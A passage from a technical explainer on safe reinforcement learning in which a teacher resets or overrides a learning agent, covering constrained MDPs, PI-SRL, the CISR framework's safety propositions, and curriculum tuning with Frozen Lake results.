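# Safe reinforcement learning under a teacher with partial knowledge of the environment and the student

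## The student, the teacher and the unsafe states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, observes the outcome, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents whose errors do damage. A typical example is a humanoid robot learning to walk, which has to try out movements to find the ones that work, and any of them may make it fall. One remedy is to add a second agent, a teacher, which steps in when the learner (the student) comes close to a fall. The teacher can be a person, a program or another machine, and it may know little about the task.

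Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a physical version of this arrangement in *Robot Trains Robot*. The student was a humanoid 0.56 metres tall, and the teacher was an industrial robot arm that held it above a treadmill by four elastic ropes. When the humanoid's torso tilted past a threshold, or the arm's sensor measured a strong horizontal pull, the arm lifted the humanoid and the exercise began again. Over the course of training, the arm moved down two centimetres, until it carried almost none of the humanoid's weight. The humanoid had already learned to walk in simulation, and twenty minutes on the treadmill roughly doubled its speed. Simulation alone had not produced that speed because simulated physics never quite matches the real floor, motors and joints.

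Without the arm, the humanoid would have had to fall to learn about falling. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. A large negative reward for falling does not help, since the student receives it only by falling. One fall is also seldom enough to learn the risk. In a simulated helicopter task, García and Fernández tested an older method that estimates the probability of a crash from experience. Its crash rate dropped only after about 3,000 episodes, when there had been enough crashes to estimate the risk. In a business simulator, where failure meant bankruptcy, there were too few bankruptcies for the same method to learn the risk at all.

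### States, actions and values

At each time step the student is in a *state* $s$, which for the humanoid would include its joint angles, tilt and speed. It chooses an *action* $a$, such as a set of motor commands, and the environment moves it to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities are the *dynamics* of the environment. The student also receives a *reward* $r$. For walking, Hu and colleagues used $r = \exp(-100\,(v - v^{\text{target}})^2)$, where $v$ is the robot's speed. With a target of 0.15 metres per second, the reward per step is 1 for a robot moving at exactly that speed and about 0.1 for one standing still.

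A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the student's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37 percent of its face value. The student looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

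States, actions, dynamics, rewards, starting states and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of such a task.

Three further quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward of a student that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation for a student that first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The *advantage* is the difference between them,

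$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

A positive advantage means that $a$ is better than what the policy does on average in that state. This helps a teacher that has to judge a single action before the episode ends.

### The constraint and its price

A designer could write safety into the reward, but would then have to decide how many metres of good walking make up for one broken ankle. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps the two apart. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$, and the task becomes

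$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

In the cases that matter here the cost usually marks failures. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, collect the failures in an unsafe set $\mathcal{D}$ and write the constraint, for an episode of $T$ steps, as

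$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{D}]\right] \le \kappa.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the student is in the unsafe set and 0 otherwise. An episode ends as soon as the student enters $\mathcal{D}$, so the sum is either 0 or 1 and its expectation is the probability of failure. Setting $\kappa = 0.01$ allows one failed episode in a hundred.

A common way to solve a CMDP is to turn the constraint into a penalty. The solver introduces a number $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and looks for

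$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, so any standard algorithm can work on it. The multiplier is the price of one unit of cost, and the solver has to find the right price as it goes. It alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price by

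$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. If the cost is above the limit the price rises, and if it is below the limit the price falls.

However, the penalty $\lambda$ rises only because the student has already exceeded the limit. Suppose a risky gait earns one point more per episode than a safe one and ends in a fall in 21 episodes out of 100, while the safe gait never fails. The limit is one fall in 100 episodes and $\alpha$ is 1. Each update then raises $\lambda$ by 0.2, and the safe gait becomes the better choice once $\lambda$ passes about 4.8, which takes 24 updates. Until then, the student keeps falling in about one episode in five. Once it switches to the safe gait, $\lambda$ starts to drop, and the risky gait may eventually become the better choice again.

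Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to this kind of oscillation and overshoot. They damped it by making the multiplier also depend on the current size of the violation and how fast it was changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised difficulty, even for methods with a single multiplier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, ran the classical update with four learning algorithms on two simulated driving tasks and measured violation rates between 55 and 81 percent during training. Their own correction lowered the range to between 29 and 71 percent. These rates count breaches of a cost limit, not crashes,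 but they are still far too high for a real road. The convergence guarantee for Lagrangian methods does not rule out such violations during training, because it holds only in the limit of infinite data.

### Safe while learning, safe afterwards

The constraint in a CMDP applies only to the policy that the solver returns, not to the policies that the student tries while learning. *Training safety* (few or no failures while the student learns under the teacher) is therefore distinct from *deployment safety* (few or no failures once the teacher has gone).

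A student can be safe during training but unsafe afterwards, or the reverse. Turchetta and colleagues, whose method CISR uses a teacher that resets the student, trained simulated spacecraft to land on the Moon. Students without a teacher failed about 1,229 times on average during training, but afterwards only 7.9 percent of their landings failed. Other students trained throughout with a teacher that caught them at the edge of a narrow funnel above the landing pad. They failed once on average during training, but 30 percent of their landings failed when they had to land alone. The funnel had kept them out of large parts of the state space, so they had never practised there.

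Safety during training may be all that matters for a robot that will always work under supervision. For most other robots, the teacher eventually has to reduce its protection, or at least let the student see what lies outside the funnel.

### Three ways to step in

An *intervention* is any act by which the teacher changes what happens to the student. It takes effect in certain *trigger states*. One such state could be the humanoid on its treadmill leaning too far forward, about to take a long stride.

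The teacher can *reset* the student, as when the arm lifts the robot and sets it upright. The lean itself triggers the reset, whatever the robot was about to do. A reset requires a way to move the student to a safe state, and it interrupts the student's experience at that point.

An *override* leaves the robot on the treadmill. A control program replaces the long stride with a short, bracing step. A rule called the *backup policy* supplies this step. The trigger in this case is a state-action pair, since the same long stride might be harmless from an upright posture. The episode can continue, which saves time, but the student now has data in which the action it chose differs from the action the robot took.

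The teacher can also *change the reward*, for example by subtracting five points whenever the torso leans past the threshold. This discourages the student from leaning again but doesn't stop the current fall, so its effect on training safety depends on how quickly the student learns from it. It combines well with the other two, because if the teacher lifts the student every time it leans, the student has little reason to stop leaning unless it also loses reward.

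### What the teacher may not know

A teacher that knew everything about the task could simply write down the right policy and skip the training. In practice it lacks some or all of the following:

- The dynamics. The teacher may not be able to predict where a given stride will take the robot, and then it cannot work out in advance which strides end in a fall.
- Where the hazards are. It may have no map of the unsafe set and may have to infer danger from a sensor reading, from past failures or from the fact that a situation is unfamiliar.
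- The student's reward. A teacher that does not know what the student is after may block a useful movement without noticing the loss.
- A good way to do the task. The robot arm has no legs and no walking policy, yet it can hold a walker upright. Turchetta and colleagues make the same point about parents, who need not be able to ride a bicycle to help a child learn.
- The student's current policy. The teacher sees what the student does, which is a sample of its behaviour, and two students with identical records may act differently in the next unfamiliar state.
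- The student's learning algorithm. Even a teacher that knows today's policy may be unable to say how a reset or a penalty will change it.

Some gaps in the teacher's knowledge matter more than others. A teacher can keep a student safe without knowing its reward or how it learns, as long as the teacher recognises danger in time and can reliably remove it. Not knowing the learning algorithm is a bigger problem when the teacher also has to choose interventions that help the student improve. But a teacher with no direct or indirect information about hazards has no basis for deciding when to intervene to keep the student safe.

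### An early case: PI-SRL

García and Fernández's algorithm PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning) is an early design in which a teacher takes over from an exploring student. It treats unfamiliarity as the sign of danger. The student stores states and the action to take in each. When it reaches a state, it finds the nearest stored one. If the distance between them is within a threshold $\theta$, the state is *known* and the student uses the stored action. Otherwise, the state is *unknown* and the teacher chooses the action. García and Fernández set $\theta$ to the average distance between successive states in a run by the teacher.

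Learning begins with an empty memory, so at first the teacher does everything. Each action it takes in an unknown state is stored in the memory, and the student gradually takes over. In a car-parking task, the student was carrying out nearly all the steps itself after 40 to 50 trials, without a collision. In the helicopter task, García and Fernández also tried plain copying, with 600,000 stored pairs of state and action from 100 flights by the teacher. The copy crashed continuously because small errors added up and led it into states that the teacher's flights had never covered. With the gradual handover, a memory of fewer than 50,000 pairs was enough for safe flight.

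A student that copies the teacher perfectly performs only as well as the teacher. To improve further, the student then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its stored actions and keeps changes that work well in its better episodes. Whenever the noise leads it into an unknown state, the teacher takes control until the student is back in a known one. The level of risk depends on $\sigma$. In 500 parking trials, $\sigma = 0.0009$ led to no collisions but hardly any improvement over the teacher. With $\sigma = 0.09$, the student earned the highest total reward of any setting but had 78.8 collisions on average. With $\sigma = 0.9$, it had more collisions and earned less reward.

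So the takeover reduced failures without ruling them out, and García and Fernández call PI-SRL completely safe only if it stops after the copying phase. Distance from past experience is a rough guide to danger. Many unfamiliar states are harmless, and if a wall stands at the edge of the known region, the student may hit it on its first step outside.

PI-SRL also requires a lot of its teacher. García and Fernández assume that the teacher can demonstrate the whole task safely, and that in unknown states it can suggest actions that lower the chance of failure and lead back to known ones. They also assume that its performance is far from optimal, since otherwise the student would have nothing to gain. The teacher doesn't need a model of the dynamics or a list of unsafe states, but it must be competent under the conditions in which the student will explore. When García and Fernández tripled the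 noise in the car's steering after the copying phase, the student repeatedly hit the wall, even with $\sigma$ at zero and the teacher ready to take over.

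## When resets near unsafe states keep learning safe: the conditions in CISR

The teacher in PI-SRL has to be able to carry out the whole task, though not necessarily well. In Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement Learning (CISR), the teacher only has to catch the student and put it somewhere safe. Turchetta and colleagues give the teacher a fixed set of interventions, all of them resets, and the teacher uses one at a time. It learns from earlier students which intervention to use at each stage, but the student's safety does not depend on a good choice, because each intervention has to keep the student safe on its own.

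### How an intervention changes the student's task

An intervention $i$ consists of a set of trigger states $\mathcal{D}_i$ and a *reset distribution* $T_i(s' \mid s)$, which gives the probability that the teacher moves the student to state $s'$ when it enters trigger state $s$. The new state always lies outside $\mathcal{D}_i$, so a reset does not immediately trigger the same intervention again. Two interventions can have the same trigger states but different resets. On a grid map of a frozen lake, Turchetta and colleagues used a soft reset, which returns the student to the tile where it stood one step earlier, and a hard reset, which returns it to the start. Both can take effect as soon as the student is one tile away from a hole in the ice.

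The rescue then becomes part of the student's environment. Under intervention $i$, the dynamics are

$$P_i(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } s \notin \mathcal{D}_i,\\ T_i(s' \mid s) & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{D}_i. \end{cases}$$

Outside the trigger states, the task works as before. In a trigger state, the student's action $a$ has no effect, the student receives zero reward for that step, and the reset distribution determines its next state. The student doesn't need to be told where the trigger states are. Since the altered task is still a CMDP, an algorithm for solving CMDPs can run in it unchanged.

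So far, however, the student has little reason to be careful. Under the soft reset, a step towards a hole costs it one move, whereas without the teacher it might go through the ice. CISR therefore limits the number of rescues as well as the number of failures. If $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,i}$ stands for the average over episodes in which the student follows $\pi$ and the teacher uses intervention $i$, the two constraints are

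$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,i}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{D}]\right] \le \kappa_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi,i}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{D}_i]\right] \le \tau_i.$$

The tolerance $\kappa_i$ limits failures that happen despite the teacher, and $\tau_i$ limits rescues. Each rescue in an episode adds one to the second sum. The student's algorithm enforces both limits with Lagrange multipliers. The multipliers still adjust late, but with a reliable teacher the delay causes extra rescues instead of failures.

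### Proposition 1: safety after the teacher has left

By Proposition 1, if $\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa$, a policy that stays within both tolerances while the teacher is present also meets the original limit $\kappa$ when the student is on its own.

To see why, we can look at the episodes that end in failure when the policy runs without the teacher. In some of them, the student enters a trigger state along the way. The teacher would not have intervened before that moment, so the student reaches a trigger state equally often with and without the teacher. With the teacher, this happens in at most a fraction $\tau_i$ of all episodes, because each such episode contains at least one rescue and the average number of rescues is at most $\tau_i$. Even if all of these episodes end in failure without the teacher, they add at most $\tau_i$ to the failure rate.

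In the remaining failed episodes, the student never touches a trigger state. The teacher would not have stepped in at all, so the same failures happened at the same rate under supervision, and $\kappa_i$ already limits them. Adding the two routes to failure gives

$$\Pr(\text{failure alone}) \;\le\; \underbrace{\Pr(\text{student enters } \mathcal{D}_i)}_{\le\, \tau_i} \;+\; \underbrace{\Pr(\text{failure without entering } \mathcal{D}_i)}_{\le\, \kappa_i} \;\le\; \kappa.$$

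Suppose the original limit allows one failure in 100 episodes, and the teacher sets $\tau_i = 0.008$ and $\kappa_i = 0.002$. A policy within these tolerances averages at most 8 rescues and 2 failures per 1,000 episodes. Without the teacher, it fails in at most 10 episodes per 1,000, which is the original limit. The actual failure rate is probably lower, since the student may sometimes get out of a trigger state without help.

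One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues doubted the proposition, arguing that if the trigger states do not include every unsafe state, a student could avoid all the trigger states and still fail somewhere else. In the published proposition, $\kappa_i$ accounts for these failures. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) later described CISR and included in the student's problem the condition that the trigger states contain every unsafe state. Under that condition, every failure passes through a trigger state, so $\tau_i \le \kappa$ is enough.

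The proposition is only as strict as the tolerances. For the soft resets on the frozen lake, Turchetta and colleagues set $\tau_i$ to 0.1, so the proposition guarantees no better than one failure in ten episodes. It also covers only policies that are already within the tolerances. It is a separate assumption that the student's learning algorithm will find such a policy given enough practice. The students trained above the narrow funnel landed poorly, but this does not contradict the proposition, because nothing guaranteed that their training would end with such a policy.

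### Proposition 2: safety while the student is learning

A student that is still learning will often exceed $\tau_i$, so its safety has to come from somewhere else. Proposition 2 gives two conditions on the intervention:

- The trigger states contain the unsafe set: $\mathcal{D} \subseteq \mathcal{D}_i$.
- No single step leads from outside the trigger states into the unsafe set: $P(s' \mid s,a) = 0$ for every $s' \in \mathcal{D}$, every $s \notin \mathcal{D}_i$ and every action $a$.

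If both conditions hold, a student that starts outside the unsafe set never enters it during training. Turchetta and colleagues say such a trigger set "blankets" the unsafe states.

The proof covers the two ways a student could enter $\mathcal{D}$. A student outside the trigger states moves according to the original dynamics, and no such move ends in $\mathcal{D}$. A student in a trigger state moves according to the reset distribution, which always puts it outside $\mathcal{D}_i$. Since $\mathcal{D}$ lies inside $\mathcal{D}_i$, the student is also outside $\mathcal{D}$. Without this containment condition, a reset could put the student in an unsafe state outside the trigger set.

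The proposition is stated for "an optimal student", but its proof in the appendix does not use optimality. The proof covers each possible step in turn, and its conclusion holds for every policy, including a random one or one that always heads for the nearest hole. The policy can also change from one step to the next, so the result applies to a student that is still learning. The teacher can therefore keep the student safe without knowing its policy or learning algorithm. It can also switch interventions at any time, provided that each one meets the conditions.

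### A corridor with a pit

For example, a corridor might have six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with a pit in cell 5. The student starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Cells 4 and 5 are the trigger states, and when the student enters either one, the teacher moves it back to cell 2. Both conditions hold, since the pit is a trigger state and a student in cells 0 to 3 can get no further than cell 4 in one move. The teacher therefore always resets the student before it reaches the pit, however many times it moves right.

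Now suppose the floor in cell 3 is slippery, and 2 percent of the moves to the right from there slide two cells instead of one, into the pit. The teacher has no chance to act, because the student never enters cell 4. In 1,000 moves to the right from cell 3, the student falls about 20 times, and the chance of at least one fall exceeds one half after 35 moves.

The same calculation works for any environment in which the second condition nearly holds. If a step from outside the trigger states ends in the unsafe set with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then $N$ steps of training lead to at most $\varepsilon N$ failures on average. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 100,000, a million steps could still lead to an average of ten failures. In many models of real machines, $\varepsilon$ is never zero. If motor noise follows a normal distribution, for example, it has no largest value, so every step has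 a tiny chance of a disastrous jerk and no useful trigger set meets the condition exactly.

In the corridor, the designer can fix the teacher by adding cell 3 to the trigger states. The student then never acts from cell 3, and even a slide from cell 2 would carry it only as far as cell 4. But the student can now practise only in cells 0 to 2, so if its task is to open a cupboard in cell 3, it will never learn to do it.

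In *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*, Sextro and Loos rebuilt CISR on two maps of a frozen lake. On one map, placing trigger states within two tiles of every hole left the student no path to the goal. They concluded that such tasks need less restrictive trigger states, which may have to allow some failures during training. With suitable trigger states, none of their supervised students failed during training on either map, whichever teaching rule they used. Such states are easy to find on a grid, because even a slip moves the student only one tile and the designer can count the tiles around each hole. Sextro and Loos expect this to be much harder in tasks with continuous states, such as car racing, and found trigger states harder to define than resets.

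The teacher also has to locate the student accurately. If it mistakes cell 4 for cell 3 once in every 50 visits, the student acts freely beside the pit as often as it would have slipped in. In one of CISR's spacecraft experiments, the students had noisy position sensors while the teacher read the exact position. A teacher can have this advantage in a laboratory with cameras on the walls, but not if it relies on the student's own sensors.

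### What the designer has to know

The CISR teacher does not need the student's reward, because it can judge progress by its own measure. In their preprint, Turchetta and colleagues say that the teacher does not need to know the dynamics either. A reviewer asked how anyone could then find a set of trigger states that covers the unsafe ones. In the published version, Turchetta and colleagues concede that whoever designs the interventions may need "approximate and local knowledge of the dynamics", although the teacher that uses them does not.

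For the corridor, this is much less than a full model. The designer has to know where the pit is, how far a student near it can travel in one step, and how to get a student from cell 4 to cell 2. Cells 0 and 1 do not matter, and neither does the exact probability of a slide. If the designer's estimate of how far the student can get is wrong, it has to be too high. A designer who assumes that all moves cover one cell is correct for 98 percent of the moves from cell 3, but the student still falls 20 times in 1,000.

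CISR therefore requires a designer to build the knowledge the teacher lacks into the set of interventions before training starts. Other methods put this knowledge in a model of the dynamics, which they update as the student gains experience. Their safety guarantees often assume smoothness, meaning that a small change in an action changes the outcome only slightly. Turchetta and colleagues object that driving violates this assumption, because a slight turn of the wheel can make the difference between a safe pass and a collision.

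Work on models has continued despite this objection. Andreas Krause, who co-wrote the CISR paper, also co-wrote *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which uses a model. Its algorithm samples a finite number of possible dynamics and lets the student do only what satisfies the safety constraints under all of them. Vignola, Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the student stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they have also tried the algorithm on real robots. The method does not need a hand-drawn set of trigger states, but its guarantee depends on whether the regularity conditions hold for the machine in question.

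### Whether the rescue works

Proposition 2 also assumes that every reset succeeds. CISR takes the interventions as given, keeps them fixed throughout training and requires each to meet the proposition's conditions. Reviewers of Turchetta and colleagues' paper considered this a strong assumption, and one wrote that a controller that always saves the student seems very hard to build by hand without intimate knowledge of the task.

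Turchetta and colleagues reply that they make the assumption for conceptual simplicity, but that it can hold in practice. They cite aircraft stall-prevention and collision-avoidance systems, which in their view guarantee "near-absolute safety". They add that even when interventions are imperfect, CISR keeps the student as safe as those interventions allow. They also note that CISR reduced training failures by three orders of magnitude in the spacecraft experiment, even though a few students crashed.

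The aircraft examples show that very reliable interventions exist, but the engineers who design a stall prevention system know in advance the angle at which the aircraft's wing stops producing enough lift. The examples are less helpful for building a rescue for a new robot whose limits nobody has measured. The reply about imperfect interventions is more widely useful, though it gives up the guarantee, and the number of failures has to be found by experiment.

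Another difficulty is that CISR models a rescue as a single step, while real rescues take time. A reviewer complained that some interventions "teleport" the student. The published version requires resets to be physically possible, but it lets the teacher use means that the student lacks, such as a hand that sets a falling cyclist upright. Suppose the student is a car travelling at 20 metres per second, and the teacher checks on it ten times a second. The car covers 2 metres between checks, so a 2-metre band of trigger states in front of a wall seems to satisfy Proposition 2. But if the teacher rescues the car by braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs another 25 metres to stop. The band has to be at least 27 metres wide, and its width grows roughly with the square of the speed.

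A state can therefore lie outside the unsafe set even when the agent can no longer avoid entering that set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) illustrates this with a cart that balances a pole. The same backup policy is run from two starting states within the permitted range. From one, the cart returns to a region where it can stay safe, but from the other it leaves the permitted range. The method therefore learns a dynamics model with uncertainty estimates and uses it to maintain a different condition from CISR's. At every step, the backup policy must be able to return the cart to the safe region within $N$ steps with a probability close to 1.

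Sometimes there is no such policy. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, built simulated tasks with points of no return. In one, a small body has to get past a region that pulls it inwards more strongly than its motor can resist. They tested an ideal shield, which overrides the student's actions and uses the simulator to check whether a state still allows a way back. With this shield, the body never got trapped, however large the region was, but it did not always reach its goal, and with the largest regions it never did.

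The ideal shield was far less useful when a robot arm had to push a cube across a table. The cube started near the edge, already sliding outwards, and the arm could not reach round to block it. At a high difficulty setting, Shaik and Venkataraman found that about 95 percent of runs ended with the cube out of reach, whether the arm had no shield, a learned shield or the ideal one. A learned detector recognised the danger very accurately throughout. In CISR's terms, a designer could have identified the trigger states almost perfectly and still have had no reset to use in them.

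This is a reason to let the teacher use outside help. Turchetta and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm, Leave No Trace, in which the student learns a policy for returning to its starting state. When Shaik and Venkataraman tested it on the moving body, nearly all runs at the hardest setting ended in the trap, while students that the simulator reset at regular intervals kept learning. For the cube, a tray below the edge of the table and within the arm's reach was enough to prevent permanent loss.

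Rescue can usually work without being perfect, and its failure rate can vary widely. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) measured one such case with simulated walking robots. When a robot's height and tilt differed too much from an upright stance, a recovery controller took over and tried to bring it back. On Ant, a four-legged robot with a weak controller, 8.7 percent of these recoveries ended in a fall. Even so, Ant had 43 times fewer training falls than under the same basic learning algorithm without a recovery controller. On HalfCheetah, a simpler robot whose recoveries failed less than one-fortieth as often, the reduction was 255-fold.

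These results support CISR's claim that imperfect interventions are still worth having, but the results depend on already having a controller. Daneshmand and colleagues trained theirs beforehand to stand and stabilise each robot, and they chose the limits of the safe region by hand. They aim for as few falls as possible rather than none, because they think nobody can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

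A student could also learn the backup policy during training, so the designer would not have to supply it. *RECREG* (2026) trains both a task policy and a backup policy for staying safe, and lets the task policy act only where it estimates that the backup policy can still keep the risk below a limit. But its guarantee assumes that every starting state already satisfies the safety limit under the backup policy. An untrained backup policy may not satisfy that assumption, even in a state from which a trained one could easily escape.

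## How the CISR teacher learns which intervention to use

The CISR teacher can learn which interventions to use by trial and error, because a poor choice slows the student's learning but doesn't endanger the student. The teacher has to find out which intervention suits a beginner and when the student is ready for another. Turchetta and colleagues compare this to cycling lessons, where training wheels help at first but eventually hold the child back.

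A student's training consists of $N_s$ *interaction units*, for example 11 units of 10,000 steps each, and the teacher uses one intervention throughout each unit. The sequence of interventions is the student's *curriculum*. The teacher chooses the next intervention using a *curriculum policy*, a rule based on what it has observed of the student. The same policy can produce different curricula for two students, since one may be ready for the second stage after two units and the other only after six.

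### The teacher's decision process

Ideally, the teacher would know the student's policy at the start of each unit, but all it can do is test the student and record the results. Turchetta and colleagues model this as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent that makes the decisions never sees the state, only signals that depend on it. For the CISR teacher, the process has these parts:

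- The state is the student's current policy $\pi_n$, which may be safe or unsafe.
- The action is the intervention for the next unit.
- The student's learning algorithm supplies the dynamics, because it determines how a unit of practice under that intervention changes the policy.
- The observation $\phi(\pi_n)$ is a set of statistics from testing the student, such as its average *return* (the total reward in an episode) and how often it needed rescuing.
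- The reward is the student's progress since the previous unit, $\hat V(\pi_n) - \hat V(\pi_{n-1})$, where $\hat V$ is the teacher's estimate of how good a policy is. For the untrained student, it is simply $\hat V(\pi_0)$.

When we add up these rewards, all the intermediate estimates cancel:

$$\hat V(\pi_0) + \sum_{n=1}^{N_s} \big(\hat V(\pi_n) - \hat V(\pi_{n-1})\big) = \hat V(\pi_{N_s}).$$

The teacher is scored only on the quality of the student's final policy. If the student's estimated value goes from 2 to 4, drops to 3 after a change of intervention and ends at 5, the teacher's total score is 5, and the temporary drop does not reduce it. A teacher that optimized each unit separately might never remove the interventions that support the student.

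The best curriculum policy is the solution to this POMDP, but the POMDP is hard to solve because the hidden state includes all the weights of the student's neural network, and the teacher doesn't know how training changes them. CISR instead tests whole curriculum policies by trial and error. The teacher uses one policy for a student's entire training, looks at the result, and tries a different policy on the next student.

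### One student after another

The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. The teacher takes on a new, untrained student.
2. Before each unit, the curriculum policy chooses an intervention based on the observations so far.
3. The student trains under that intervention, starting from the policy it had at the end of the previous unit.
4. The teacher tests the student and records the statistics.
5. After the last unit, the teacher scores the finished student. It then uses the scores of all students so far to choose a curriculum policy for the next one.

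Turchetta and colleagues liken this to the way human societies improve their teaching over generations of students. They don't expect every student along the way to learn a policy that is safe without the teacher, because the teacher is still learning and will give some students bad curricula.

### A curriculum policy with a handful of parameters

Each student provides only one final score, so the teacher cannot tune a complicated rule. Turchetta and colleagues therefore restrict the teacher to rules that look only at the latest observation and switch interventions at most $K$ times. The observation consists of two numbers, both measured under the current intervention $i$. One is the student's average return $\phi_1$, and the other is the amount $\phi_2$ by which its rescues per episode exceed the tolerance $\tau_i$. The teacher moves on to the next intervention when

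$$\phi_1 \ge \omega_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi_2 \le \omega_2,$$

that is, when the student earns enough and needs few enough rescues.

A teacher with $K$ switches has $3K+1$ parameters, made up of $K+1$ interventions and two thresholds for each switch. This gives four parameters for one switch and seven for two. A teacher with one switch might, for example, start with the narrow funnel and change to the wide one when the return reaches 150 and rescues are no more than 0.1 above the tolerance.

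A rule of this kind cannot respond to a student that gets worse, because it switches interventions only after good results. It also depends on the student's return. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues noted that the theory allows the teacher to use its own measure of progress, but the teacher in the experiments has to know the return that the student is trying to maximise. The claim that a CISR teacher can work without the student's reward is therefore untested.

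### Tuning the teacher with GP-UCB

The teacher now has to find the parameter values that lead to the best finished students. Each trial is expensive, because it takes a student's whole training, and noisy, because two students taught in the same way will end up with different scores. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed an algorithm for such problems called GP-UCB. It fits a *Gaussian process* to the results so far. This is a statistical model that predicts a score $\mu(x)$ for any untested setting $x$, together with a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that is small near tested settings and large far away from them. The algorithm then tries the setting with the highest optimistic estimate,

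$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \; \mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\beta$ controls how much it favours uncertain settings. Suppose one setting has a predicted score of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a predicted score of 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If $\sqrt{\beta}$ is 2, the optimistic estimates are 5.2 and 5.6, so the next student trains under the second setting. If that student does badly, the estimate for this setting drops and the algorithm looks elsewhere.

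Srinivas and colleagues proved that the algorithm's average shortfall from the best setting goes to zero for many common types of Gaussian process. De Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012), in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations*, put the rate at about $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ noisy observations, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many students. The proof also requires the score to vary smoothly, in a technical sense, with the parameters, and a change from one intervention to another is a jump. A reviewer complained that Turchetta and colleagues use the algorithm as a heuristic for the POMDP without proving bounds on its performance there. With only a few dozen students, experiments are a better guide than the theorem to whether the search works.

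### Frozen Lake

The first experiment used a map of 10 by 10 tiles with many holes. A student moves in the direction it chooses with probability 80 percent and slips to each side with probability 10 percent. It gains 6 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 points for every other move. The student sees the map but not the trigger states.

The teacher had three interventions and could switch between them twice. Two were soft resets, which moved the student back one step and had a tolerance of 0.1. One of these took effect one tile away from a hole, and the other took effect two tiles away. The third was a hard reset, which returned the student to the start. It took effect one tile away from a hole and had a tolerance of zero.

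Turchetta and colleagues then trained ten new students under each teaching rule and tested them without a teacher. They repeated the whole procedure three times, including the search for a curriculum policy, with these average results:

| Teaching rule | Success after training | Failures per student in training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum policy | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset, one tile from a hole | 85.0% | 0 |
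| Soft reset, two tiles from a hole | 82.7% | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| Bandit curriculum | 57.4% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |

Training lasted 110,000 steps, so a student without a teacher fell through the ice about once every 36 steps. The students with a teacher never fell, as Proposition 2 predicts. The choice of intervention did not affect safety during training, but it determined whether the student almost always reached the goal or never did.

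### Why soft resets stop helping and hard resets stop learning

The soft reset lets a student make mistakes with little penalty. Suppose a shortcut saves six moves, but one time in ten the student slips into a trigger state from which it would fall into a hole if nobody helped. Under the soft reset, the student loses only a move or two when it slips, so the shortcut is worth taking. The shortcut also stays within the tolerance, since the student needs 0.1 rescues per episode on average. Once the teacher is gone, the same shortcut ends one episode in ten in a hole. Turchetta and colleagues say that students under soft resets improve quickly and then plateau because the training environment lets them recover from errors in a way that the real one does not.

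The tolerance should limit such falls to one episode in ten, but it may not have done so here. Students trained with the one-tile soft reset missed the goal in 15 percent of episodes. Unless the student wandered without falling in at least a third of these, some students had not learned to stay within the tolerance by the end of training.

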